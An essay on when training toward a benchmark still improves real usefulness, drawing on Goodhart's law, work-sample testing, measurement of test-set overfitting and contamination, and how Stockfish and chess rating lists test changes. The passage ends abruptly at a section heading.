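# When training toward a benchmark is harmless because the benchmark's task is the goal

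## What it means for a test to be the task itself

A benchmark is a fixed test that developers run on an AI system to measure how well it does a kind of work and to compare it with other systems. For example, the builders of a benchmark for fixing software bugs collect a few hundred bug reports from public software projects and store each one with the project's code from before the bug was fixed. A model reads the report and edits the code. A program then runs the project's automated tests on the edited code and counts the repair as correct if the tests pass. The model's score is the share of repairs counted as correct.

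Four terms describe the parts of such a test. An *item* is one question or problem, here a single bug report with its repository. The *task distribution* is the whole population of problems from which the items are drawn, with their frequencies. It might be every bug reported and fixed in those projects over ten years, with trivial bugs as common as they actually were. The *target* is the work that users want done, in the mix in which it arises, judged by its value to them. The target can differ from the task distribution. For example, a company that buys a coding model may want it to work on private code in another programming language, and may care whether its engineers can understand the fix a year later. The *scoring rule* is the procedure that turns an answer into a mark, such as running automated tests or asking a judge.

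Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they train their models to do well on them. A common worry is that the scores then stop measuring anything. Some reply that training toward a test does no harm if the test consists of the work people want done. They usually cite chess ratings or repairs of real software bugs.

### Goodhart's sentence and its paraphrase

The worry is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account of its origin, posted online, describes central banks that wanted to control inflation, had no direct means of doing so, and thought they could manage the money supply. Of the several measures of money, each country tended to choose the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. That was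 not so surprising in itself after an oil shock and a property boom and bust, but Goodhart was struck that in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the authorities had chosen as their target.

At a conference in Sydney that year, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

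After Britain reformed its monetary policy in 1971, the money supply became less closely connected with spending, even though statisticians counted it correctly. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the British experience after the reform "troublesome and at times unhappy". Banks had begun to compete for deposits, and at times in 1972 and 1973 a company could borrow from one bank and earn more by depositing the money at another. These loans increased the money supply without financing any purchases.

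Most people know Goodhart's law from a paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. The paraphrase is easier to remember than the original, but it makes a much larger claim. Goodhart's point was that when a statistical regularity connects a quantity the authorities can change to one they care about, changing the first tends to break the connection. Strathern's version mentions only one quantity, so it appears to condemn every target. Writers on AI mostly use the law in a wide sense too. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to any metric that people use so hard that further optimization stops helping or does damage, with a note that the original wording was about regularities.

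The writer Dan Davies uses this difference to defend targets in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and regulates a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. Similarly, someone who wants to eradicate smallpox can count smallpox infections. Central banks have largely given up on targeting the money supply and now target the inflation rate itself. Davies grants that this policy has problems, but says they are not the ones Goodhart had. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies notes that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he is unlikely to have thought that targets in themselves were a mistake.

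### The reply as an argument

When the defence is applied to benchmarks, it needs more than a resemblance between the test and the task. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The items come from the target: they are a fair sample of the work that users want done, in the mix in which it arises.
2. The scoring rule gives high marks to answers that users value and low marks to answers that they do not.
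3. The gain from training toward the test carries over to unseen items of the same kind.
4. Therefore a higher score means a better product.

The argument that a higher benchmark score means a better product depends on three conditions. The gain must carry over from a few hundred bug reports to the whole task distribution, the benchmark must fairly sample the work of actual users, and the scoring rule must reward repairs that those users would pay for. Each condition can fail while the other two hold. A model may have memorized the published repairs for a representative, soundly scored set of bugs and be no use on next week's bugs. Another may repair unseen bugs in public projects very well but do poorly on a company's private code. A third may have learned to write repairs that pass the automated tests but break a feature that no test covers.

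Each premise can hold partially, and one can try to measure how far it fails. If the mix of bugs in the test differs slightly from the mix users face, most of the gain will still reach them. The argument concludes only that the model gets better at the target work. A model may become better at repairing bugs and worse at explaining them to a beginner. The argument also doesn't justify treating a bug-fixing score as a measure of general intelligence.

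Davies applies the same thought to schools. He thinks the fault people call "teaching to the test" is really "not testing for the outcomes you want". If the exam consisted of what pupils ought to be able to do, preparing them for it would simply be teaching. This puts the blame on the examiner rather than the teacher, and for benchmarks it would put the blame on whoever chose the task rather than the developer who trains on it. A commenter on the later post agreed about the fault but doubted it could be fixed, arguing that nobody can really test what we want education to accomplish, least of all at the scale of a modern society. The objection seems right where nobody can sample the target, since Davies's solution depends on doing so.

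Davies concedes that aiming at the thing one cares about "doesn't guarantee success", because gaming the system is a more general and more complicated phenomenon than the one Goodhart noticed. In the later post, he claims that outputs are not proxies for anything and "can't be gamed". These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one is better supported. Another reader pointed out that smallpox figures include only the cases that someone detects and reports. An official could lower the number by testing fewer people, or by making it clear to doctors that reporting smallpox would hurt their careers. The same reader noted that it would be unwise to let a central bank compile the inflation statistics by which the public judges it. Goodhart similarly warns that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation when they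 notice it.

Davies would class the smallpox example as inaccurate measurement, a separate problem from Goodhart's law. That distinction is reasonable, but it does little to help someone buying a model. A thermostat with a candle under its sensor will let the room go cold, even though temperature is the right thing to control. In the argument above, inaccurate measurement is a failure of the scoring rule, and choosing the items more carefully won't fix it.

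### Samples and signs

In 1949, well before anyone spoke of Goodhart's law, the psychologist Florence Goodenough made a related distinction between tests that serve as samples and tests that serve as signs. A score is read as a *sample* when it is taken to indicate how someone would do on more of the same task, and as a *sign* when it is taken to indicate some wider ability. The same test can be either, depending on how its score is read. An employer who needs a typist and gives a typing test reads the result as a sample. If he takes fast typing as evidence of a diligent character, he reads it as a sign.

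Employers long normally selected staff by looking for signs of how they would behave. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), a review for the US National Research Council, quotes a 1968 protest against this practice by Wernimont and Campbell. They objected to tests as "indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" and wanted samples of the behaviour itself. They advised searching an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires and, failing that, setting a piece of the work or a simulation of it.

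In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), the Harvard psychologist David McClelland argued that the best testing is "criterion sampling", where the criterion is the performance the tester ultimately cares about. To find out how well someone drives, he argued, a tester should give them a driving test, not a written test of following directions or a general intelligence test. He contrasted this with how Boston chose its police officers, using a three-hour exam that required candidates to know words like "quell" and "lexicon". He thought a tester who wanted good officers should follow some of them around, list what they do, and draw the test from the list.

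McClelland's treatment of practice matters most for benchmarks. Psychologists kept the answers to many of their tests secret because they feared people would "fake" a high score by practising. McClelland took the need for secrecy as a sign of a bad test. Verbal analogies predict school grades fairly well, though schoolwork hardly ever involves analogies. A pupil who drills them gets better at analogies but not at schoolwork, so the score stops predicting grades, a small-scale example of the collapse Goodhart described. With criterion sampling, the tester can announce what the test will involve and how to prepare for it, and teacher and pupil can work openly on raising the score. "Faking a high score is impossible if you are performing the criterion behavior," McClelland writes, giving reading, spelling and driving as examples.

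He also saw difficulties with the approach. One project that followed it listed more than fifty skills for a single woodworking apprenticeship. It identified the manual skills of a service station attendant very well but had found no simple way to measure whether the attendant was pleasant to customers. A test made up of the parts of a job that are easy to mark may omit a part that customers care about a good deal.

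The evidence that Smith reviews favours samples over signs as predictors, but it is less one-sided than McClelland's rhetoric. Psychologists measure a test's predictive power by its correlation with later performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a 1974 survey of more than sixty studies, 70 per cent of the correlations between hands-on work samples and job proficiency reached 0.40, against 41 per cent for samples of verbal work. But a larger statistical review in 1984, which compared ways of selecting people on their current performance, found nearly equal average correlations of 0.54 for work samples and 0.53 for a combined score for mental and physical aptitude. Barrett and Depinet (1991) attacked McClelland's claim that a test must resemble the job to predict performance on it. McClelland (1998), in *Identifying competencies with behavioral event interviews*, reports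 their further charge that nobody had shown competency tests to be any better than intelligence tests.

The reply about benchmarks can still hold if a sign and a sample predict equally well, as they may before candidates start training. These correlations measure how well a test predicts, but do not by themselves show what would happen if candidates trained hard for it. If McClelland is right about analogies, only the sample would keep its value after such training.

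Two other findings in Smith's review show why a test should be compared with the job even when the two look alike. A 1971 study gave sewing machine operators three tests that were almost identical to parts of their work, one of them on a standard production machine geared down to a lower speed. The scores were almost uncorrelated with the operators' piece-rate earnings (−0.02, −0.06 and −0.08), and the study offered no explanation. Smith suspects the earnings figures, but sewing on a slowed machine may also fail to measure the speed that piece rates reward. In the other finding, tests of decision-making had a median correlation of 0.75 with performance in an assessment centre, which is itself a set of job-like exercises. The psychologists who collected the figures warned that such a result may show only that two similar tests agree with each other.

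The driving test shows what is right in McClelland's position and what it leaves out. A learner who practises for the test spends hours on junctions, parking and hill starts, all of which she will do once she has her licence. An examiner who knew about this practice would have no reason to mark her down, because it has made her a better driver and her higher mark reflects that.

Suppose another candidate finds out that the examiner always uses the same route, and learns it by heart. He knows that the speed limit drops after the bridge and that a hedge hides the traffic at the third turning. He passes without a fault. He really drove, so by McClelland's standard he performed the criterion behaviour. But the route was meant to represent all other roads, and on those he may not know where to look. He has mostly learned the test items. Some of his practice, such as steering and braking, will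 help him elsewhere, and the examiner can find out how much by testing him on a different route. McClelland's claim that faking is impossible therefore holds only if the candidate doesn't know in advance which few instances of the behaviour the test will contain. A spelling test that could use any word in the dictionary meets this condition, unless the pupils have already seen the list of twenty words.

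The same questions apply to a chess rating, a processor test or an AI benchmark, one for each premise of the reply:

1. Do the items come from the work that users want done, in the mix in which it arises?
2. Does the scoring rule give the higher mark to the answer that is worth more to those users?
3. Does the gain appear on items that the developer cannot have seen?

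## Fitting the task and fitting the items

After training, a model may score higher on a bug-fixing benchmark because it fixes bugs better in general, or only because it fixes the few hundred bugs in the benchmark better. *Task fitting* is training that improves performance on unseen items from the test's task distribution. *Item fitting* is training or selection that raises the score on the test's own items but not on unseen items of the same kind. The driving-test candidate who practised junctions fitted the task, while the one who memorized the route mostly fitted the items.

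W. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, drew nearly the same line for teachers in *Teaching to the Test?* (2001). In item-teaching, as he called it, a teacher builds lessons around the questions on a test or close copies of them. In curriculum-teaching, the teacher aims at the knowledge and skills that the questions represent. Popham approved of curriculum-teaching but wanted item-teaching stopped, because a pupil's score then no longer supports conclusions about what else the pupil can do. His distinction depends on what the teacher aims at, while task fitting and item fitting differ in their results. A developer may train on a test's items without meaning to, because someone had posted them on a web page that was included in the training data.

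A training run can fit both the task and the items, so it helps to work out how much of a rise in score comes from each.

### The three gaps

We can compare four averages for a single model. The first is its score on the test's own items. The second is its expected score on *fresh items*, which are new items that are drawn in the same way as the old ones and that the developer cannot have seen. The third is its expected score on users' actual requests, under the same scoring rule. The fourth is the value of its work on those requests, on the same scale. For bug repairs, the share that users accept can serve as a proxy for this value.

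Writing E[...] for an average, the three gaps are:

- item gap = E[mark on the test's items] − E[mark on fresh items]
- task gap = E[mark on fresh items] − E[mark on users' requests]
- scoring gap = E[mark on users' requests] − E[worth on users' requests]

Now add them up. The average mark on fresh items appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The average mark on users' requests cancels in the same way. Only the two ends remain:

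**test score − worth to users = item gap + task gap + scoring gap**

This is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how models learn. Each gap corresponds to one premise of the reply. If the gain carries over to unseen items, the item gap doesn't grow. If the test samples users' work fairly, there is no task gap, and if the scoring rule matches users' judgments, there is no scoring gap. The sizes of the task gap and the scoring gap depend a little on the order of the steps, since one could instead ask what the model's work on fresh test items is worth before turning to users' requests, but the total stays the same.

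In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had already divided the gap between a model's results on two tests in a similar way, into the effect of adapting the model to the old test, the difference between the populations the two tests were drawn from, and chance. Their breakdown only covers results on tests, so it leaves out how useful the model's work is to anyone.

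A gap that stays constant does no damage to the argument about training. Suppose a model's score exceeds its worth to users by 20 points before training and by 20 points afterwards. Anyone who reads the score as the share of users' bugs that the model will fix is badly wrong on both occasions, but the rise in the score equals the rise in worth. The gain in score differs from the gain in worth only by the amount that the gaps grow or shrink:

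**gain in score = gain in worth + growth of the item gap + growth of the task gap + growth of the scoring gap**

In an invented example, a model initially repairs 50 per cent of the bugs in a benchmark and 50 per cent of fresh ones. On bugs that users send in, 44 per cent of its repairs pass the automated tests, and users accept 30 per cent. The developer then trains the model toward the benchmark.

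| Invented figures, in per cent | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the test's items | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Score on fresh items | 50 | 64 | +14 |
| Score on users' requests | 44 | 54 | +10 |
| Repairs that users accept | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Item gap | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Task gap | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Scoring gap | 14 | 18 | +4 |

The score rises by 20 points, but worth rises by only 6. Of the 14-point difference, 6 points come from the item gap, perhaps because the model has memorized some published repairs. Another 4 come from the task gap, because the model has learned habits of public projects that are less useful in a company's private code. The last 4 come from the scoring gap, because more of its repairs pass the tests but contain something that users reject.

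The training did help these users, so the reply is right about the direction of the change, but it is wrong about the size by a factor of more than three. Fresh items would have exposed only part of the problem, since the model improved by 14 points on bugs it had never seen, but 8 of those points did not benefit users. A gap can also shrink, which may hide growth in another gap.

### Choosing among versions by their scores

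Item fitting happens in two ways. The training data may include the test's answers, or the developer may make many versions of the model and keep the one with the best score. Choosing by score can inflate the result even if nobody has seen the answers.

Suppose a test has 500 items and a version of the model would succeed on half of all such items. Its score will be about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, because some draws of 500 items suit it better than others. If the developer has 1,000 equally good versions whose scores vary independently, the highest score will be about 57 per cent, and publishing it would produce an item gap of about 7 points. Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same items, so choosing the highest scorer gains less from luck.

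Statisticians can limit this effect for a list of versions fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Take scores as fractions between 0 and 1, and assume that someone drew the *n* items independently from the task distribution. For one version fixed beforehand, the probability that its test score misses its true score by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For *k* versions, the probability that any of them misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

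**ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )**

With 500 items, 1,000 versions and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10. So there is at least a 95 per cent chance that none of the thousand scores is off by more than about 10 points. For a single version the margin would be 6 points, and for a million versions 13. The number of versions has little effect because it enters only through its logarithm, and adding items reduces the margin much more than testing fewer versions does.

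The bound fails when the choice of versions depends on earlier scores, as it usually does. Developers run the test, see what helped, change the model and run the test again. The thousandth version then depends on the previous 999 scores, and through them on the particular items in the test. The bound would have to cover every version the developer might have built after any possible sequence of scores, which can be far more than the thousand actually built.

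Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack on a contest in which every answer is yes or no. The attacker submits many lists of random answers and keeps those that score slightly better than chance, which is about half of them. For each question, she then takes the majority answer among the lists she kept, which combines their small advantages on the scored questions. The error grows like √(k/n), while for versions fixed in advance it grows only like √(ln k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the attacker's error ten times as large, but the error for versions fixed in advance only about 1.4 times as large. In a simulation with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted for the public ranking, the final list did far better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

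Something similar can happen without cheating. In *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an honest analyst working on pure noise. A *holdout* is a set of examples that an analyst keeps out of training to check results on. The simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 in the holdout, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label. He looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in the training data, kept those whose relation also appeared in the holdout, and combined the strongest into a classifier. With 500 measurements, the classifier's accuracy was above 63 per cent on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent because the labels were random. The holdout result was too high because the analyst had used the same holdout to choose the measurements and to test the classifier.

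Both cases depend on how much information about the test gets back to the developer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a longer paper by the same group, makes this precise. If all the feedback a developer has received fits in ten bits, it can lead to at most 1,024 different next versions, and the bound for a fixed list can cover them all. An organizer who wants to reuse a test can therefore limit the feedback.

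Dwork and colleagues do this with a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst may explore the training data freely. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, the program compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the training figure, which reveals little about the holdout beyond that agreement. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. In the experiment on pure noise, this kept the reported accuracy within the program's small tolerance of the true accuracy. In the blog post *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) puts the limit on safe reuse at roughly the square of the number of examples in the holdout.

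Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and suits a public ranking. If a team's new version beats its previous best by a set margin, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again and learns only that the new version was not a clear improvement. With a margin of one point, a score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many versions the team submits. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even when each depends on the scores before it. This bound covers only the best score so far, not the score of every version. The error also shrinks more slowly as the test grows, with the cube root of the number of items instead of the square root.

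The two researchers recomputed the rankings for the 1,785 usable submissions to a real contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the method that lets contestants severely overfit a ranking based on few examples. Rationing scores also doesn't help when a model has already seen the answers or when a test samples the wrong work.

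### Reused tests in practice

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two public tests. In CIFAR-10, a model sorts small pictures into ten classes, while ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand classes. If choosing models by score did as much harm as it can in the worst cases, the harm should have shown up there.

Recht and colleagues checked this by rebuilding both tests. They took new pictures from the original sources. For ImageNet the source was Flickr, and they used only pictures uploaded in a similar period. They also reused the instructions given to the people who had checked the original labels. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 pictures, and the new ImageNet test had 10,000. Recht and colleagues then ran models from across the decade on the old and new tests.

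Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83 per cent to 72. But the ranking hardly changed. The old leader came third, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's boom, stayed in 64th place. The later models also gained at least as much on the new pictures as on the old. Two models 5 points apart on the old ImageNet test were typically about 5.5 points apart on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 a 5-point lead grew to about 8.5. If a decade of tuning had mostly fitted the items, as the large drops might suggest, the later models would have gained much less on the new pictures.

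Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. For ImageNet, they had asked at least ten paid workers per picture whether it showed the class, and recorded the share who said yes. They then made three tests from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. On the test with an average share of 73 per cent, close to the original test's 71 per cent, models scored about 12 points lower than on the original. With an average share of 85 per cent they scored 3 points lower, and with 93 per cent they scored 2 points higher. The seemingly minor choice of which correctly labelled photographs to include moved the scores by 14 points.

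Harder pictures lower the scores without changing the classifiers' order much. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which they do not claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill *s*, each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's average score is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A higher μ lowers every classifier's score, but a classifier with a higher *s* still scores above one with a lower *s*.

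The drop in scores therefore probably came mostly from a difference between two task distributions that were meant to be the same. The researchers could not rule out that tuning had also added a roughly constant number of points to every model's drop. By the argument above, a constant item gap would leave the measured progress intact. A slowly growing gap is harder to rule out, because models that score close together near the top of an easy test spread out on a harder one, and this could hide some loss among the later models.

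Contests on Kaggle, a website where companies and researchers set prediction problems for the public, avoid this difficulty. Kaggle normally splits a contest's test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to which part. They see only their public score during the contest, and Kaggle picks the winners by private score. Since the two parts differ only by chance, the public score minus the private score directly estimates the item gap.

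In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made this comparison for 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of item fitting. In the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points of zero and was as likely to be negative as positive. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the public score, the gap was sometimes real but typically below 1 point. In one contest with more than 24,000 submissions, the leading public scores were about 1 point too high. Five contests had much larger differences. One of these had a non-random split, one had recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very few examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with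 considerable variance.

A determined contestant can still fit the items. In a contest to pick out signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. Most contestants apparently don't do this. That may protect a test because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, an analyst who only checks whether a new version clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder without knowing it.

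These results are good evidence that ordinary tuning by score does little harm on a large test, but weaker evidence about a benchmark with a few hundred items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, twenty times as many as in the calculation above. The evidence is also limited because the Kaggle contestants never saw the answers.

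### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and benchmark questions and answers are often on the web too. For example, the bugs in SWE-bench, a widely used bug-fixing benchmark, come from public projects that have published the fixes. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of contamination by training dozens of small language models from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set added to the training text. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems from mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

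With up to ten copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around a hundred copies, the scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, a hundred copies would make up about 2 per cent of the training text, much more than a stray web page would contribute.

The researchers then changed the problems. One version kept the numbers and reworded the text, and another kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answers. The contaminated models solved almost none of the problems in either version, no more than models trained without the test, so nearly all their gain was item gap. They had fitted the items even more narrowly than Popham's item-taught pupils, who would at least manage a close copy of a question they had practised. A model trained on many such copies might pass the changed-numbers check and still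 fail on a new competition problem, so the check detects only the crudest kind of item fitting.

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained the contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems, as a developer might to make a model better at mathematics, and measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct solutions. Models that had seen more than ten copies of the test became worse at this on the original test items, but most of the models became better on problems with changed numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models were learning something general while forgetting the solutions they had memorized. Someone who looked only at the original items would have thought that the extra training had failed.

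Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, which limits what the experiment can show. A leaked solution might teach a more capable model a method it could use elsewhere, so the same leak would cause both task fitting and item fitting. A capable model may also need fewer copies. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) studied seven existing models with up to 65 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks. It searched the training data for passages from each test and compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the items that seemed clean. Even passages that occurred only once in the training data mattered, and larger models gained more from contamination where there was still room to improve. The threshold of ten copies therefore probably doesn't hold for large models.

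The comparison with clean items can mislead, however, because the leaked items may be harder or easier than the rest. If they are the hard ones, setting them aside leaves an easy test, and the model's score on it will still be too high. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this with pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. The two models in each pair had the same training, except that one also saw items from several tests, with up to 256 copies of an item. The other model's answers show what the contaminated one would have scored without the leak. When the leaked items were the hard ones, removing them did not recover the clean score. To recover it, the researchers also had to estimate how often the model would have answered those items correctly without seeing them.

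Wei and colleagues propose that developers insert a few test items into the training data and record which ones. They can then see how the model behaves on items it has certainly memorized and use that to correct the rest of the score. As few as ten inserted items were enough to calibrate a simple detector of memorized items. The detectors almost perfectly recognized items that the model had seen 64 times or more, but did little better than chance on items it had seen once. Only the developer can insert items, so anyone else who wants to know the item gap has to write new items and run the model on them.

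## Chess ratings

A chess player's rating depends only on the results of rated games, so raising it honestly means winning more of them, which is what the player is trying to do.

The usual rating system comes from Arpad Elo, an American physicist. It turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the first player's expected score per game is

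**E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

For a rating lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. Over a hundred games, the higher-rated player should score about 64 points, perhaps from 44 wins, 40 draws and 16 losses. For a lead of 400 points, E is 0.91.

After each game, the federation changes a player's rating by K × (actual score − E), where E is the predicted score and K is a constant such as 20. With K = 20, a player rated 100 points above the opponent gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a loss. Over many games, these changes tend to move ratings toward values that predict scores accurately. People who test chess programs usually calculate all the ratings at once from a complete set of results, but rating differences predict scores in the same way.

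Because the formula uses only differences between ratings, adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change nothing, so the overall level has to be set some other way. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) lowered the ratings of all the programs on its list several times. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for chess programmers, the SSDF subtracted 100 points in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with human players.

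For someone who wants a program that wins, the scoring rule is about as good as it can be, because nobody disputes a checkmate. The choice of opponents and starting positions remains open.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Stockfish is a free chess engine (a program that chooses moves) that has led most rating lists for years. Volunteers propose changes to its code, and other volunteers lend their computers to play the changed version against the current one. The two versions play each opening twice, once with each colour. A statistical test is updated as results come in, and the match stops when there is enough evidence to accept or reject the change.

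One change from April 2024 sped up the engine's use of the neural network that evaluates positions, without altering how it judges them. One forum member measured about 7 per cent more positions per second. Stefan Pohl, who runs an independent rating list in Berlin, copied the results of the match to a computer chess forum (Pohl, 2024, *SPCC*). Each side had 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

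The test compared two hypotheses, a gain of 0.5 points and a gain of 2.5 points, on a scale that adjusts for how much results vary. Because this match had many draws, those gains equal about 0.2 and 1.2 ordinary Elo points. As games finish, the test calculates how many times more probable the results are under the larger gain than under the smaller one, and takes the logarithm. The developers had set both error rates at 5 per cent, so the change passes if the logarithm rises above ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and fails if it falls below −2.94.

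This change passed after 12,936 games, or 6,468 pairs, with a value of 2.95:

| Points for the new version from a pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 7 | 1,278 | 3,633 | 1,540 | 10 |

The new version scored 6,602 points, or 51.04 per cent. Elo's formula converts that score to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.5104/0.4896), or about 7.2 Elo points. The official estimate was 7.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.2 to 9.9. It is probably lower because it corrects for a match that stops as soon as the evidence looks good, which tends to happen during a lucky run. Another forum member objected that only a match of fixed length gives a good estimate of the gain.

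An advantage of 51 to 49 is too small to notice by watching the games, but Pohl called the change impressive and said that it was very rare for one to pass after so few games. Passing was not quite enough to get it into Stockfish. When a new build appeared without it, a forum member explained that the change had caused crashes with one Windows compiler and that its code still needed tidying. A match between two working copies doesn't detect such defects.

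Stockfish's developers optimize the measure directly by selecting for score over many versions. They mostly avoid an item gap because every proposed change has to win new games.

The engines became much stronger. In *VLTC Stockfish testing*, Pohl (2026) reports matches of 3,000 games between Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, and each of its predecessors, with 30 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, scored 36.9 per cent, putting it 94 rating points behind. Each of the four releases in between did better than the one before it. The margins of error are 8 or 9 points, so some of the gains between consecutive releases are uncertain, but the total gain is clear. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines so far above human strength no longer have a realistic human rating.

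### Openings and opponents

The size of these gains depends heavily on how the games begin. The best engines now draw most of their games against each other when they start from ordinary openings. Pohl therefore collected openings in which White is clearly better but not yet winning, and has each engine play both sides.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the rival engine Komodo, tested both kinds of openings in *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (Kaufman, 2023). He ran a thousand-game match with each, at 2 minutes plus 1 second per move. Stockfish 16 gained 45 Elo points over its predecessor with Pohl's openings and 11.5 with a standard set. With a thousand games, each figure could easily be off by ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of more than thirty. Kaufman expected the gain with the standard set to shrink further with longer games or more processors.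 He concluded that "Elo gains only have meaning now with the details specified".

Part of the difference comes from how the rating formula handles draws. Suppose nine games in ten are drawn and the stronger engine wins the tenth. Its score is 0.55, which the formula converts to a lead of only 35 points, however much better it plays. Unbalanced openings turn some of those draws into wins, so the same improvement in play raises the rating more. Kaufman's figures therefore don't show that three quarters of the improvement was illusory.

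But the unbalanced games also test a narrower set of skills. White won 9,835 of Pohl's 27,000 games from 2026, Black won 40, and 17,125 were drawn, so an engine can gain points almost only by winning more of its better positions, as White, or drawing more of its worse ones, as Black. In earlier results, Pohl (2025) found that the August 2025 version of Stockfish took about 93 per cent of the possible points with White and 43 per cent with Black.

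The people who keep rating lists disagree about whether to test engines from unbalanced openings. Pohl (2024), in *ShashChess*, argued that balanced openings have no future because the draw rate climbs toward 100 per cent as engines and computers improve. Graham Banks, who tests for the CCRL list, replied that unbalanced openings were good entertainment but "useless for a meaningful rating list", and that he would rather watch engines play for an advantage. Andreas Matthies, who wrote the engine RubiChess, considered unbalanced openings perfectly fair as long as both engines play both sides. Uri Blass pointed out that the engine that plays better from unbalanced openings might, in theory, not play better from ordinary ones.

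Blass's point matters most for the reply about training. Pohl likes his openings partly because they spread the engines out, with about 700 points between the first and the sixteenth when he counted each pair of games as one result. A wide spread makes the order more certain, but it could also come from a skill that users seldom need. Kaufman found that Stockfish improved with both kinds of opening, and Banks himself said that it still won more often than other top engines from balanced ones. The size of the gain depends on the kind of opening, though, so someone who studies ordinary openings can expect less from a new release than its rating gain suggests. According to Pohl, the main engine tournaments use unbalanced openings, so for someone who wants to win those tournaments, the rating tests the right task.

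The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Stockfish's developers test a change against the previous version, while independent rating lists test it against many other engines. Pohl guessed that the 7 points from the 2024 match would become about 3 on his list. Another forum member expected a pure gain in speed to carry over well, but nobody in the discussion had measured this. Pohl's guess is plausible because two nearly identical engines share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a small advantage in speed decides more of the games between them. Someone replying to Kaufman also said that his smaller figure explained the results on CCRL and CEGT, two independent lists. However, both lists had kept to balanced openings, so their results reflect the openings as well as the opponents.

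### A book prepared for particular rivals

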